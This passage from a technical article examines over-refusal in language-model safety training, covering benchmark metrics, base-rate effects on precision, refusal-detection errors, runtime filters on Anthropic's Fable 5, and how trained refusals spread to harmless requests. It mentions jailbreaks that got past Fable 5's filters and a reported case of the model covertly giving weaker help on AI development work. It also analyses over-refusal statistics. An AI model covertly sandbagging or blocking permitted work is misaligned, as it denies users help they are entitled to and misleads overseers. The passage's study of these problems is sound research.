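| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
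| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first of the 19 models by overall refusals, and Grok 4.20 ranks seventh. When the models are ranked by J on the high-risk prompts, Grok is first and Kimi falls to thirteenth because it refuses harmless prompts almost as often as risky ones.

The choice of harmful prompts also changes the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks eighth by J on the high-risk prompts but second on the control prompts. Weidener and colleagues prefer to use the high-risk prompts because telling matched prompts apart is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. But the high-risk prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds a bacterial toxin could help neutralize it, so some content rules would allow the request. Under such rules, Claude's 100% refusal rate on these prompts would be over-refusal, and Gemini's 17% would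 be closer to correct.

The control prompts avoid this dispute, but there are only 15 of them. If a model's five answers to each prompt always agree, a perfect score shows only that the model would refuse at least 82% of such prompts, with 95% confidence.

J also treats a percentage point of over-refusal and a percentage point of under-refusal as equally bad. Few people would accept that when the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon. Some tests therefore give correct refusals more weight, but then a cautious model can score well without being useful. If correct refusals carried two-thirds of the weight in an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. Readers need the two underlying rates whatever the formula.

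### Current models and the layer that refuses

A refusal can come from the trained model or from a runtime filter in the interface. The distinction matters to anyone evaluating a harm judge, because the judge shaped only the model. Suppose a filter blocks 30% of harmless prompts and the model refuses 4% of the rest. The observed refusal rate is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 32.8%

If better training halves the model's own refusals, the observed rate falls only to 31.4%. A team that tested through the interface would conclude that the training had almost no effect.

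Anthropic's results in the biology test show how hard it can be to separate a model's own refusals from a filter's. Every time one of its four models refused a control prompt, the response was a content-filter notice. In the main test, the judges assigned 99.8% of the Claude refusals to the same reason, "safety policy", which suggests a few standard messages. Weidener and colleagues therefore treat the refusal rates as properties of Anthropic's whole service. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33.3% with Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7, which could be due to a new filter, training or both. The rise brought no gain on the high-risk prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

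How often the Claude models refused also depended heavily on the task. On harmless human proteins, the four models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

Applied Scientific Intelligence's online table, *RefusalBench*, adds later models and ranks them by J on the control prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless prompts, fewer than Opus 4.7 but many more than the earlier versions, and scored 0.43. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra refused none of them and scored 0.93. Two of the three judges changed between the original test and these additions, which may explain small differences from the older results.

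Anthropic's newer Fable models show the same split between model and filter. The company's June 2026 system card reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely over-refused prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The card also describes some worse responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm, but changes to the Claude app's system prompt largely fixed them. However, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found refusal rates near 100% for Fable 5 on biology and cybersecurity questions. These findings are compatible because they cover different subjects and the outside testers reached the model through its filters.

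Fable 5's refusals are also harder to count because it often passed a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of declining. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, saw this on about 8% of the tasks in its general intelligence index, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Two sets are more informative because a single blended score hides both the refusals and the change of model.

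Anthropic loosened some of these filters in August 2026, cutting Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses because of the model's greater cybersecurity abilities. It reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

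Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two models released in November as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. An approved organization could measure the effect of those safeguards more cleanly by giving both models the same harmless prompts under the same settings. Refusals that appeared only with Fable would then come mainly from the added safeguards.

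Recent outside figures for the newest OpenAI and Google models cover under-refusal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often a single jailbreak attempt, which tries to trick a model out of its safeguards, obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. In the chemical test, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In the biological test, they succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These tests don't measure over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get the best possible score, 0%. The biology results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do cover over-refusal, but both companies have since released newer generations.

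On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index combines five evaluations, including versions of OR-Bench and of a cybersecurity test, plus the company's own test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same harm type and averages the two success rates, giving more weight to refusals.

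The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment. A good score therefore shows that a model can separate clear harm from harmless requests on the same subjects, but it is weak evidence about dual-use requests. The index also tests proprietary models through their developers' interfaces, including any filters, while open models run locally without safety classifiers. These are the conditions a motivated attacker would face, but a gap between a proprietary model and an open one may not reflect any difference in training.

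The benchmarks contain far more borderline and harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, so these percentages don't predict how often a model refuses in everyday use.

### When the benchmark repeats the judge's mistakes

Using a model similar to the harm judge to filter a benchmark's prompts may remove the same harmless requests that the policy learned to refuse because of the judge's false positives, in which case the benchmark will not measure those refusals.

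In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts that the content rules allow, 100 are about medication doses. During training, the harm judge flagged every answer about doses, and the policy now refuses all 100 of those prompts and 2% of the others, so its true over-refusal rate is 11.8%. A model with the same bias screens the prompts for the benchmark and rejects 90 of the dose questions as harmful. The policy refuses 28 of the remaining 910 prompts, so the measured rate is 3.1%.

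The error grows if the screening model moves the 90 rejected prompts into the harmful set. Suppose that set already contains 500 truly harmful prompts and the policy refuses 400 of them. The extra 90 refusals count as correct and raise the measured refusal rate on harmful prompts from 80% to 83%. The measured J is then 0.80 instead of its true value of 0.68, because the screening model and the harm judge share a bias.

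Shared misses distort the results in the same way. If both models classify a forbidden request as harmless, the policy learns to answer it, and the benchmark counts the answer as a success.

Using a different company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The Qwen team graded its trained policies with two models other than the training judge, and those graders disagreed about the hybrid policy. Weidener and colleagues didn't let judge models grade their own companies' products, which protects against favoritism. Neither precaution helps with weaknesses that many models share, such as the susceptibility to refusal wording that Feng and colleagues found in guard models.

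The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the prompts that the screening model rejected. If they read 300 and find none that the content rules allow, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of wrong rejections, with 95% confidence. They should also read extra samples on any topic where the harm judge raised false alarms before training. Official lists, like those behind the biology prompts, provide labels that don't depend on a model's output, but a list of dangerous organisms doesn't show whether a model should answer a particular request about one of them.

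### Errors in detecting refusals

After collecting the answers, the team has to identify the refusals. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* data includes scores from a detector of this kind for 26 models on 150 prompts from each set. It also includes the full answers, so others can regrade them with a better method.

Phrase lists tend to miss refusals in unusual wording. Weidener and colleagues applied one to only the first 600 characters of each answer to the control prompts. On 150 other answers, its labels matched those of the three judge models 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase list missed.

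A language model can make the opposite mistake and label a real answer as a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues asked models to answer survey questions by choosing a number on a scale, which made it easy to check whether a response contained an answer. They detected refusals with a phrase search followed by a small language model, Gemma 3 4B. Three people then read 500 responses that Gemma had labeled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained a real answer. The readers almost always agreed (kappa = 0.976).

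The researchers also wrote a set of rules to find such mistakes automatically. The rules flagged 138 of the 500 as probable answers, and the readers confirmed 123 of those. The rules flagged 79,818 (36.5%) of all 218,901 detected refusals.

Relabeling these as answers reduced the average gap in refusals between sensitive and neutral questions only slightly, from 7.3 to 6.2 points. But the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points for FANAR-1.9B, an Arabic-specialized model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 points for another model, Aya Expanse 8B. Both models tend to write long, hedged answers that wander off topic, and the detector often misclassified these as refusals. Averaging over 26 models hid the problem almost completely. A team training a single policy could get a misleading result if the detector often misclassifies that policy's answers.

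The check covered only answers that the detector had labeled as refusals, so it couldn't measure how many refusals the detector missed. A complete test also includes a sample of the answers that the detector didn't label as refusals. The team can then correct the refusal count with the formula used earlier for a harm judge.

Such corrections matter most when refusals are rare. Suppose a policy refuses 2% of harmless prompts, and the detector finds 95% of refusals but also flags 3% of ordinary answers. The measured rate is

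0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.8%

About 61% of the detected refusals are then ordinary answers. If training makes the policy's answers more hedged, the detector may flag more of them, and over-refusal will seem to rise even though the policy refuses no more often. So the team should have people recheck the detector on answers from each version it wants to compare.

### Counting partial and hedged answers

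Some disagreements about refusal rates come from definitions. Weidener and colleagues sort answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response. An indirect refusal changes the subject or answers a modified version of the task, while a partial answer does the task but leaves out something important. Here is how the rate on the high-risk prompts grows as the definition widens:

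| Model | Direct refusals only | Plus indirect refusals | Plus partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 27.2% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4% | 17.0% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 36.2% |

Gemini seems either permissive or about as cautious as Grok, depending on how the team counts partial answers. Nine models often gave partial answers to the high-risk prompts, and the judges found a safety-related reason for only 32.4% of those answers. The rest may reflect missing information or limited ability, so it would be a mistake to treat every partial answer as a safety decision.

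The team should treat partial answers differently depending on the request. If the request is harmless, it should check whether the user received the part that mattered and report partial answers separately from refusals. If the content rules forbid the request, it should judge the answer by the information it contains, because usable instructions are still unsafe with a warning at the top.

The rules may require a partial answer to a dual-use request, so counting that answer as half a refusal would penalize correct behavior. Zhang and colleagues score the quality of such safe completions separately from over-refusal.

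The team should also classify hedged responses by their content. The mislabeled survey answers followed three patterns. In some, the model said that it lacked data and then gave an estimate. In others, it declined to offer a personal opinion but gave a number as an illustration. Both contain an answer, so the team should count them as answers and record the hedging separately. In the third, the researchers asked the model to respond as a resident of a particular country, but it responded as an AI assistant. If it still gave a number, it did not refuse, but it failed to follow the instruction, and the number may not answer the question.

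Non-responses, such as truncated or off-topic output, also need a separate category. *RefusalBench* counts them as refusals in the headline rate defined in its methods section, but its results tables use direct and indirect refusals instead. The choice affects the refusal rate for DeepSeek R1, which never refused a high-risk prompt but failed to give a usable response in 4.7% of attempts. If an output was cut off by a length limit, raising the limit may be enough to fix it, but a team that counts the output as a refusal could change the reward instead.

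## From benchmark rates to refusals in real traffic

If a policy refuses 20% of the borderline prompts in a benchmark, the number of users who get a wrong refusal depends on how often real requests resemble those prompts. To work out how many of the policy's refusals are correct, we also need the *base rate*, the share of requests that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, a judge or policy with good test results can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags or refuses.

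### Precision when harm is rare

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* presents LR-GUARD, a guard with 99.03% precision on WildJailbreak. It catches 96.70% of the harmful requests (its *recall*) and wrongly flags 9.05% of the harmless ones. Together, these three figures imply that about 90.5% of the test requests are harmful. The guard's precision is high partly because the test contains so few harmless requests that it could wrongly flag.

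In 100,000 requests with a base rate of 1%, the same error rates give

- harmful requests flagged: 1,000 × 0.967 = 967
- harmless requests flagged: 99,000 × 0.0905 = 8,960
- precision: 967 / (967 + 8,960) = 9.7%

Nine in ten flags are now wrong, although the guard hasn't changed. Its "harmless" verdicts are almost always right, since only 33 of the 90,073 requests it passes are harmful. At this base rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1% for most of its flags to be right, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right.

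The assumption that the error rates stay the same is a strong one. Here are the results for the same guard on five test sets, with the precision that each pair of error rates would give at a base rate of 1%:

| Test set | Harmful share | False alarms | Precision on the test | Precision at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 91% | 9.05% | 99.0% | 10% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 54% | 40.11% | 73.3% | 2% |
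| XSTest | 44% | 4.00% | 95.0% | 19% |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 6.08% | 91.7% | 13% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 5.34% | 56.6% | 15% |

ToxicChat consists of real requests to a chatbot, so it shows the effect without an assumed base rate. The guard catches 91% of the toxic requests and wrongly flags only 5% of the others, yet 43% of its flags are wrong.

Everyday requests are easier to classify than most of these. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 0.06% of ordinary requests about mathematics, programming and similar subjects. If LR-GUARD had the same false positive rate on all harmless traffic, its precision at a 1% base rate would be 94%. A guard's precision can therefore vary widely depending on which harmless requests it receives.

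### A million requests

The same is true of a trained policy, so estimating its wrong refusals requires a separate refusal rate for each kind of request. The shares and refusal rates in this example are illustrative.

| Kind of request | Share | Requests | Refusal rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 |
| Harmless but borderline | 5% | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |
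| Ordinary | 94% | 940,000 | 0.1% | 940 |

The policy wrongly refuses 10,940 requests, which is 1.1% of the 990,000 harmless requests but 54% of all 20,440 refusals. Someone who reads a sample of refusals will correctly conclude that the policy is usually wrong when it refuses, even though it answers almost all harmless requests.

The result depends mainly on the share of borderline requests. In the next table, that share varies while the harmful share stays at 1%, and ordinary requests make up the rest.

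| Borderline share | Wrong refusals | Harmless requests refused | Refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2,980 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 5% | 10,940 | 1.1% | 54% |
| 10% | 20,890 | 2.1% | 69% |
| 20% | 40,790 | 4.1% | 81% |

The share of refusals that are wrong also depends on how many requests are harmful. If 5% of traffic is borderline, 92% of refusals are wrong when 0.1% of requests are harmful, and 19% are wrong when 5% are harmful.

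In the original example, halving the refusal rate on borderline requests would prevent 5,000 wrong refusals, while halving it on ordinary requests would prevent 470. But a team needs good evidence that the ordinary rate is as low as 0.1%, because a rate of 1% would mean 9,400 wrong refusals instead of 940. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 ordinary prompts without a refusal.

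### Adjusting a judge's score

A judge's probability of harm also depends on the base rate in the data behind it. If a judge learned from a set that was half harmful, its scores need adjusting before anyone reads them as probabilities for real traffic. The adjustment uses odds:

odds in traffic = odds from the score × (odds of harm in traffic / odds of harm in the original data)

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. In the balanced data the odds of harm were 1 to 1, and at a base rate of 1% they are 1 to 99. The adjusted odds are 4/99, or about 0.04, which is a probability of 3.9%.

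| Score on balanced data | Probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

Cutoffs need the same adjustment. The cost rule's 20% threshold for a mild harm corresponds to a score of about 0.96 from this judge. Adjusting the scores doesn't change their order, so it won't help a judge whose scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

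The formula assumes that the judge's scores were calibrated on the balanced data and that traffic differs from that data only in the proportion of harmful requests. Within each class, requests in traffic must resemble the examples in the dataset. This often fails for harmless requests, because the harmless half of a safety dataset consists of requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about killing a process.

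The traffic example has five borderline requests for every harmful one. If the judge's harmless examples were all borderline and ordinary requests never score as high as 0.8, the adjustment should compare harmful requests with borderline ones only. The adjusted odds are then 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, and the probability of harm is 44% instead of 4%. Because the same score can correspond to either probability, a team should check the adjustment by having people label real requests that scored around 0.8.

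### What the base rate means for training

A judge with low precision in traffic can still be right in most of its flags during training, because it scores answers to prompts that the team selected, and those prompts usually contain far more harm than traffic does. With the WildJailbreak error rates, 98% of a judge's flags would be correct if the policy gave five harmful answers for every harmless one. That share would fall to 91% if harmful and harmless answers were equally common, and to under 10% if only 1% of answers were harmful.

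The classifier's false-alarm rate is 9.05% in all three mixtures. The expected reward for answering a harmless request depends on that rate and not on precision, so the point at which refusing the request becomes the better option is also the same in all three, as long as the two-option model holds.

The mixture does determine which errors get the most weight in the parameters that all requests share. Here are the expected errors for 6,000 training prompts, if the policy gives one harmful answer to each harmful prompt and one harmless answer to each of the others:

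| Mixture | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful prompts per harmless one | 91 | 165 |
| Half harmful | 272 | 99 |
| 1% harmful | 538 | 2 |

The first mixture has the fewest false alarms, but it also has the fewest harmless prompts from which the policy could learn to answer, so it may not be the safest choice against over-refusal.

Training on the same mix of prompts as real traffic would create a different problem. Under a pass/fail safety reward, a group of answers to an ordinary request provides no training signal unless the judge flags at least one of them. Llama Guard 3 flags 0.07% of ordinary answers, so if its errors are independent, about 0.6% of groups of eight would contain a flag, and every flag would be a false alarm. It makes more sense to train on many harmful and borderline prompts, with a reward for answering the harmless ones, and to weight the results by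 traffic shares when estimating how often the model will refuse in use.

Those shares differ greatly between deployments. For example, a policy might refuse 80% of harmless questions about medication doses. If such questions make up 0.1% of a general assistant's traffic, the policy wrongly refuses 800 of them per million requests. In a hospital's tool where they make up 30% of traffic, it wrongly refuses 240,000 per million.

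Individual users also send different mixes of ordinary and borderline requests. At the refusal rates in the million-request example, a person who sends 100 ordinary requests has about a 10% chance of getting any refusal, while a nurse who sends 50 ordinary and 50 borderline requests can expect about ten refusals. Most of the errors fall on people like the nurse, and an average over all users hides this.

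### Measured shares of harmful traffic

Most public figures on harm in chatbot traffic count "toxic" text rather than requests that content rules forbid. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, at least one of two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation, flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of chatbot messages as toxic. WildChat was more toxic than the other chat datasets it was compared with, so it may not represent typical traffic.

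*ShareChat* (2025), which covers conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, uses the same two classifiers and describes Detoxify as detecting six categories: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. "Toxicity" includes comments that are merely rude. Detoxify can therefore flag a message from a user who swears at a chatbot while asking for help with a spreadsheet, but may not flag a polite request for a poison recipe.

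The classifiers' false alarms also inflate such figures when harm is rare. If the two classifiers together missed 10% of toxic messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the correction formula from earlier would reduce the 10.46% to a true share of 6.4%. If they wrongly flagged 9%, the true share would be 1.8%. These error rates are hypothetical, but guards' false alarm rates vary by well over four percentage points between test sets.

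LR-GUARD's results imply that about 7% of ToxicChat's test set is labeled toxic. This share doesn't depend on the output of these classifiers, but it measures toxicity rather than violations of a particular set of content rules.

The unit of counting can change the measured rate even more. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of emotional relationships between people and chatbots, found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of dialogues. It counted harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence that scored above 0.5. A long dialogue has many chances to exceed that threshold. If 3% of messages did so independently, 26% of ten-message dialogues would contain at least one. In practice, harmful messages tend to cluster, so converting between per-message and per-dialogue rates requires the underlying data. The study's users also discussed intimate subjects, and a coding assistant would presumably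 see far less harmful content.

None of these figures can replace the 1% and 5% in the traffic example. A team with access to its own logs can estimate these rates by labeling a random sample, but the estimate is imprecise when harmful requests are rare. If people find 10 forbidden requests among 1,000, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 5% borderline traffic and the same refusal rates, the share of refusals that are wrong could be anywhere from 39% to 70%.

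Sampling the refusals themselves is easier. Labeling 300 of them would give the share that is wrong to within about 6 percentage points, without needing the base rate. Under-refusals are much harder to find. In the example, the policy answers 979,560 requests, and only 500 of those are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain one or none. A team can instead sample more heavily from the answers that a judge scores as most suspicious, include some of the rest, and weight the two groups as it did when testing the judge.

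### The filters on Claude Fable 5

The experience of Claude Fable 5 users in June 2026 shows that a low average rate can come with many visible errors. These errors came from runtime filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The programming interface blocked flagged requests by default and gave developers a reason.

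In its launch statement, Anthropic estimated that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The estimate includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken one. It does not give the filters' precision or their false-alarm rate per request. For example, if 4% of sessions triggered a filter once and every session contained 20 requests, only 0.2% of requests would have triggered it.

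Precision could still be very low. At a 4% rate, the filters would intervene in 40,000 out of a million sessions. If 2,000 of the million sessions contained something the filters were meant to stop, and the filters caught all of them, the other 38,000 interventions (95%) would have affected harmless sessions.

The errors also fell unevenly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If biology made up 2% of sessions and every one triggered a filter, those sessions would add only two percentage points to the average intervention rate, but biologists would face an intervention every time. Some programming work had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on 100% of ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. According to Axios' *Anthropic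 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the interventions were a major criticism among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that they were one reason users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Many of these interventions were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The cost rule can justify such blocks when the harm is severe enough.

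Soon after launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

A separate restriction affected far less traffic but was harder for users to notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 could deliberately give weaker help with some AI development work without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. If that estimate counts requests, it is about 300 in a million, so the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.03% even if every intervention was wrong. Critics objected to the secrecy, and a June 11 revision of Anthropic's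 *System Card* (2026) describes a new version that falls back to an Opus model instead.

Two later figures from Anthropic are both about 85% but cover different requests. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. If the new filter still caught everything it should, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were on requests the new rules allow. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, gives its 85% figure for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

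In its September announcement, Anthropic also says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This reduction comes partly from a more accurate classifier and partly from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities. Neither percentage can be used to update the "less than 5%" figure, because Anthropic's statements don't break down the original interventions by topic.

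Learned refusals were far rarer in Anthropic's tests. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5, ran without the runtime safeguards and refused 0.03% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5, with its filters active in both tests, refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app, so the app's system prompt probably explains most of the difference. These rates don't contradict the complaints about fallbacks, because a user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 usually still gets an answer.

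These rates come from test prompts and not from live traffic, but they can be put into a rough calculation. In the companion test of harmful prompts, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time, and Fable 5 in the app did so 98.51% of the time. Applied to a million requests with a 1% base rate, and counting every harmless response to a harmful prompt as a refusal, the results are:

| Configuration | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Refusals that are wrong |
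|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no runtime safeguards | 297 | 9,709 | 3% |
| Fable 5 in the Claude app | 4,851 | 9,851 | 33% |

An increase of less than half a percentage point in over-refusal raises the share of wrong refusals elevenfold. The true number of wrong refusals is probably lower in both rows, because most harmless traffic is less sensitive than the test prompts. The number of correct refusals is also too high, since some harmless responses redirect the user without refusing.

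A filter with a wide safety margin would make a poor harm judge for training, even if it works well at runtime. When the filter wrongly flags a biology question in the Claude app, the user gets an answer from a less capable model, and Anthropic can later retrain the filter without changing Fable 5. If a team used the filter's classifications as a reward, the model being trained would learn to refuse the questions inside the margin, and narrowing the filter afterward would not remove those refusals.

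## Finding the cause of a wrong refusal and correcting it

Suppose a trained policy refuses to explain how to neutralize a small acid spill, although the content rules allow it. The refusal could come from a runtime filter, a false alarm by the harm classifier during training, a reward that never favored answering, a tendency learned in earlier training, or generalization from similar requests that were harmful. Each cause needs a different correction, so it helps to find the cause before changing the reward.

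### A diagnostic procedure

The team should sample many outputs at each step. If a policy refuses a request 5% of the time, eight samples will contain no refusal about two-thirds of the time.

1. **Check for a runtime filter.** Run the model without the filter, then with and without the deployment system prompt. If the refusal disappears when the filter is off, the model didn't produce it. If it disappears without the system prompt, that prompt contributes.
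2. **Rescore the request and good answers.** Give the harm judge the request, about 20 good answers and a typical refusal, with the same judge version and instructions as in training. If it flags the good answers, or labels the request malicious in a design where that label sets the reward, the likely cause is a false alarm. If it passes them, compare the total rewards. When a refusal earns as much as a good answer, the problem is the lack of a reward for answering.
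3. **Look at the starting model.** Send it the same request under the same settings. If it already refused about as often, the refusal is a habit from earlier training.
4. **Look at similar harmful requests in the training data.** Find the closest ones, rewrite them so that the content rules allow them, and send the rewrites to the policy. If it refuses close rewrites more often than distant ones, and did not do so before training, refusal has probably spread.

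Several causes can act together, as when a safety-only reward leaves an earlier habit of refusing in place.

A low refusal rate in the starting model doesn't fully rule out earlier training as the cause either. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), six versions of a model refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, but their refusal rates diverged under identical preference training. The total probability that the model assigns to a list of standard refusals is a more sensitive measure. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses it to detect a growing tendency to refuse before any refusal appears in the output.

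In step 4, the team should also rescore answers to similar harmless requests. If the judge flagged those answers during training, the model may have generalized the refusal from these false alarms. A short training run that changes only the suspected cause is the best way to confirm it, since the other checks only show which explanation fits.

### How refusals spread to similar requests

Refusals can spread to harmless requests even when every classifier verdict is correct, because training on a harmful request changes parameters that the policy also uses for harmless requests.

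In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping the rest. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each harmless prompt in three versions, progressively less similar to the original. The least similar version of the filing cabinet prompt was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

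The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions on harmful prompts paired with refusals. In one run they used only those examples, and in another they gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and ordinary helpful answers a weight of 0.8. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless prompts:

| Harmless prompt | Before training | Refusals only | Mixed with ordinary answers |
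|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

All the refusals in the training data were responses to harmful prompts, so false alarms can't explain these results. In the mixed run, refusals became steadily less common as the prompts became less similar to the harmful ones, as the spreading explanation predicts.

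How far refusals spread to harmless prompts varies greatly with the model and topic. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports refusal-only training for 30 combinations of model and topic. In every combination, the model refused 93% to 100% of harmful prompts, but refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%.

Training a model to refuse requests on one topic can also make it refuse safe requests on others. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on those requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which cover different subjects, also rose from 2% to 74%. If the team searches only for training prompts on the same topic as the wrongly refused request, it can therefore find nothing in step 4 even when refusal has spread from another topic.

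*Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes the spread of refusals to overlap between the gradients for different requests. A gradient describes how each parameter would have to change to make an output more likely. The more the gradients for two requests overlap, the more learning to refuse one changes the probability of refusing the other. The gradients for harmful XSTest prompts and their harmless lookalikes overlapped heavily throughout fine-tuning.

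The training set in that experiment contained 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. After training on this set, Qwen2.5-7B refused 34% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 66% of those in a sample from OR-Bench. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10% partway through training. The tracked example prompt asked what happens when a hurricane forms.

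Adding harmless lookalikes with helpful answers should counteract this, but it may not be enough. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on correctly labeled harmful, ordinary and lookalike examples. The paper notes that refusals are highly repetitive. The gradients from harmful examples were similar to one another, so their effects added up, while the gradients from helpful answers were more scattered.

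They also found that the harmful gradients overlapped more with the gradient for refusing a lookalike than with the one for answering it. Each update on harmful examples therefore changes the log-odds of refusing the lookalike by about

step size × (overlap with refusing − overlap with answering)

For instance, with a step size of 0.01 and overlaps of 0.6 and 0.1, each update adds 0.005 to the log-odds of refusal. If nothing counteracted this and the overlaps stayed constant, 600 updates would add 3, which multiplies the odds by 20 and raises a refusal rate of 2% to 29%. Chen and colleagues show that this mechanism is enough to push a model toward refusing, but they don't claim it is the only cause of over-refusal.

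Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but Xue and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. In a run that mixed harmful prompts with ordinary ones, refusals of the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, a public test set, rose from 10% to 67%. The model still refused none of the school mathematics problems in another test, whereas after supervised fine-tuning with the same ordinary data it refused 95.8% of them. Under reinforcement learning, then, refusals spread mostly to requests that resembled harmful ones, much as in the guard-only run with Qwen.

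The absolute rates are less certain than the changes within each study. Xue and colleagues counted refusals with a list of phrases and found that Llama 2 7B refused 4.9% of OR-Bench's hard prompts before training. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade the answers and found that the same model failed to comply with 73.5% of nearly the same set.

### Telling a wrong judgment from a wrong action

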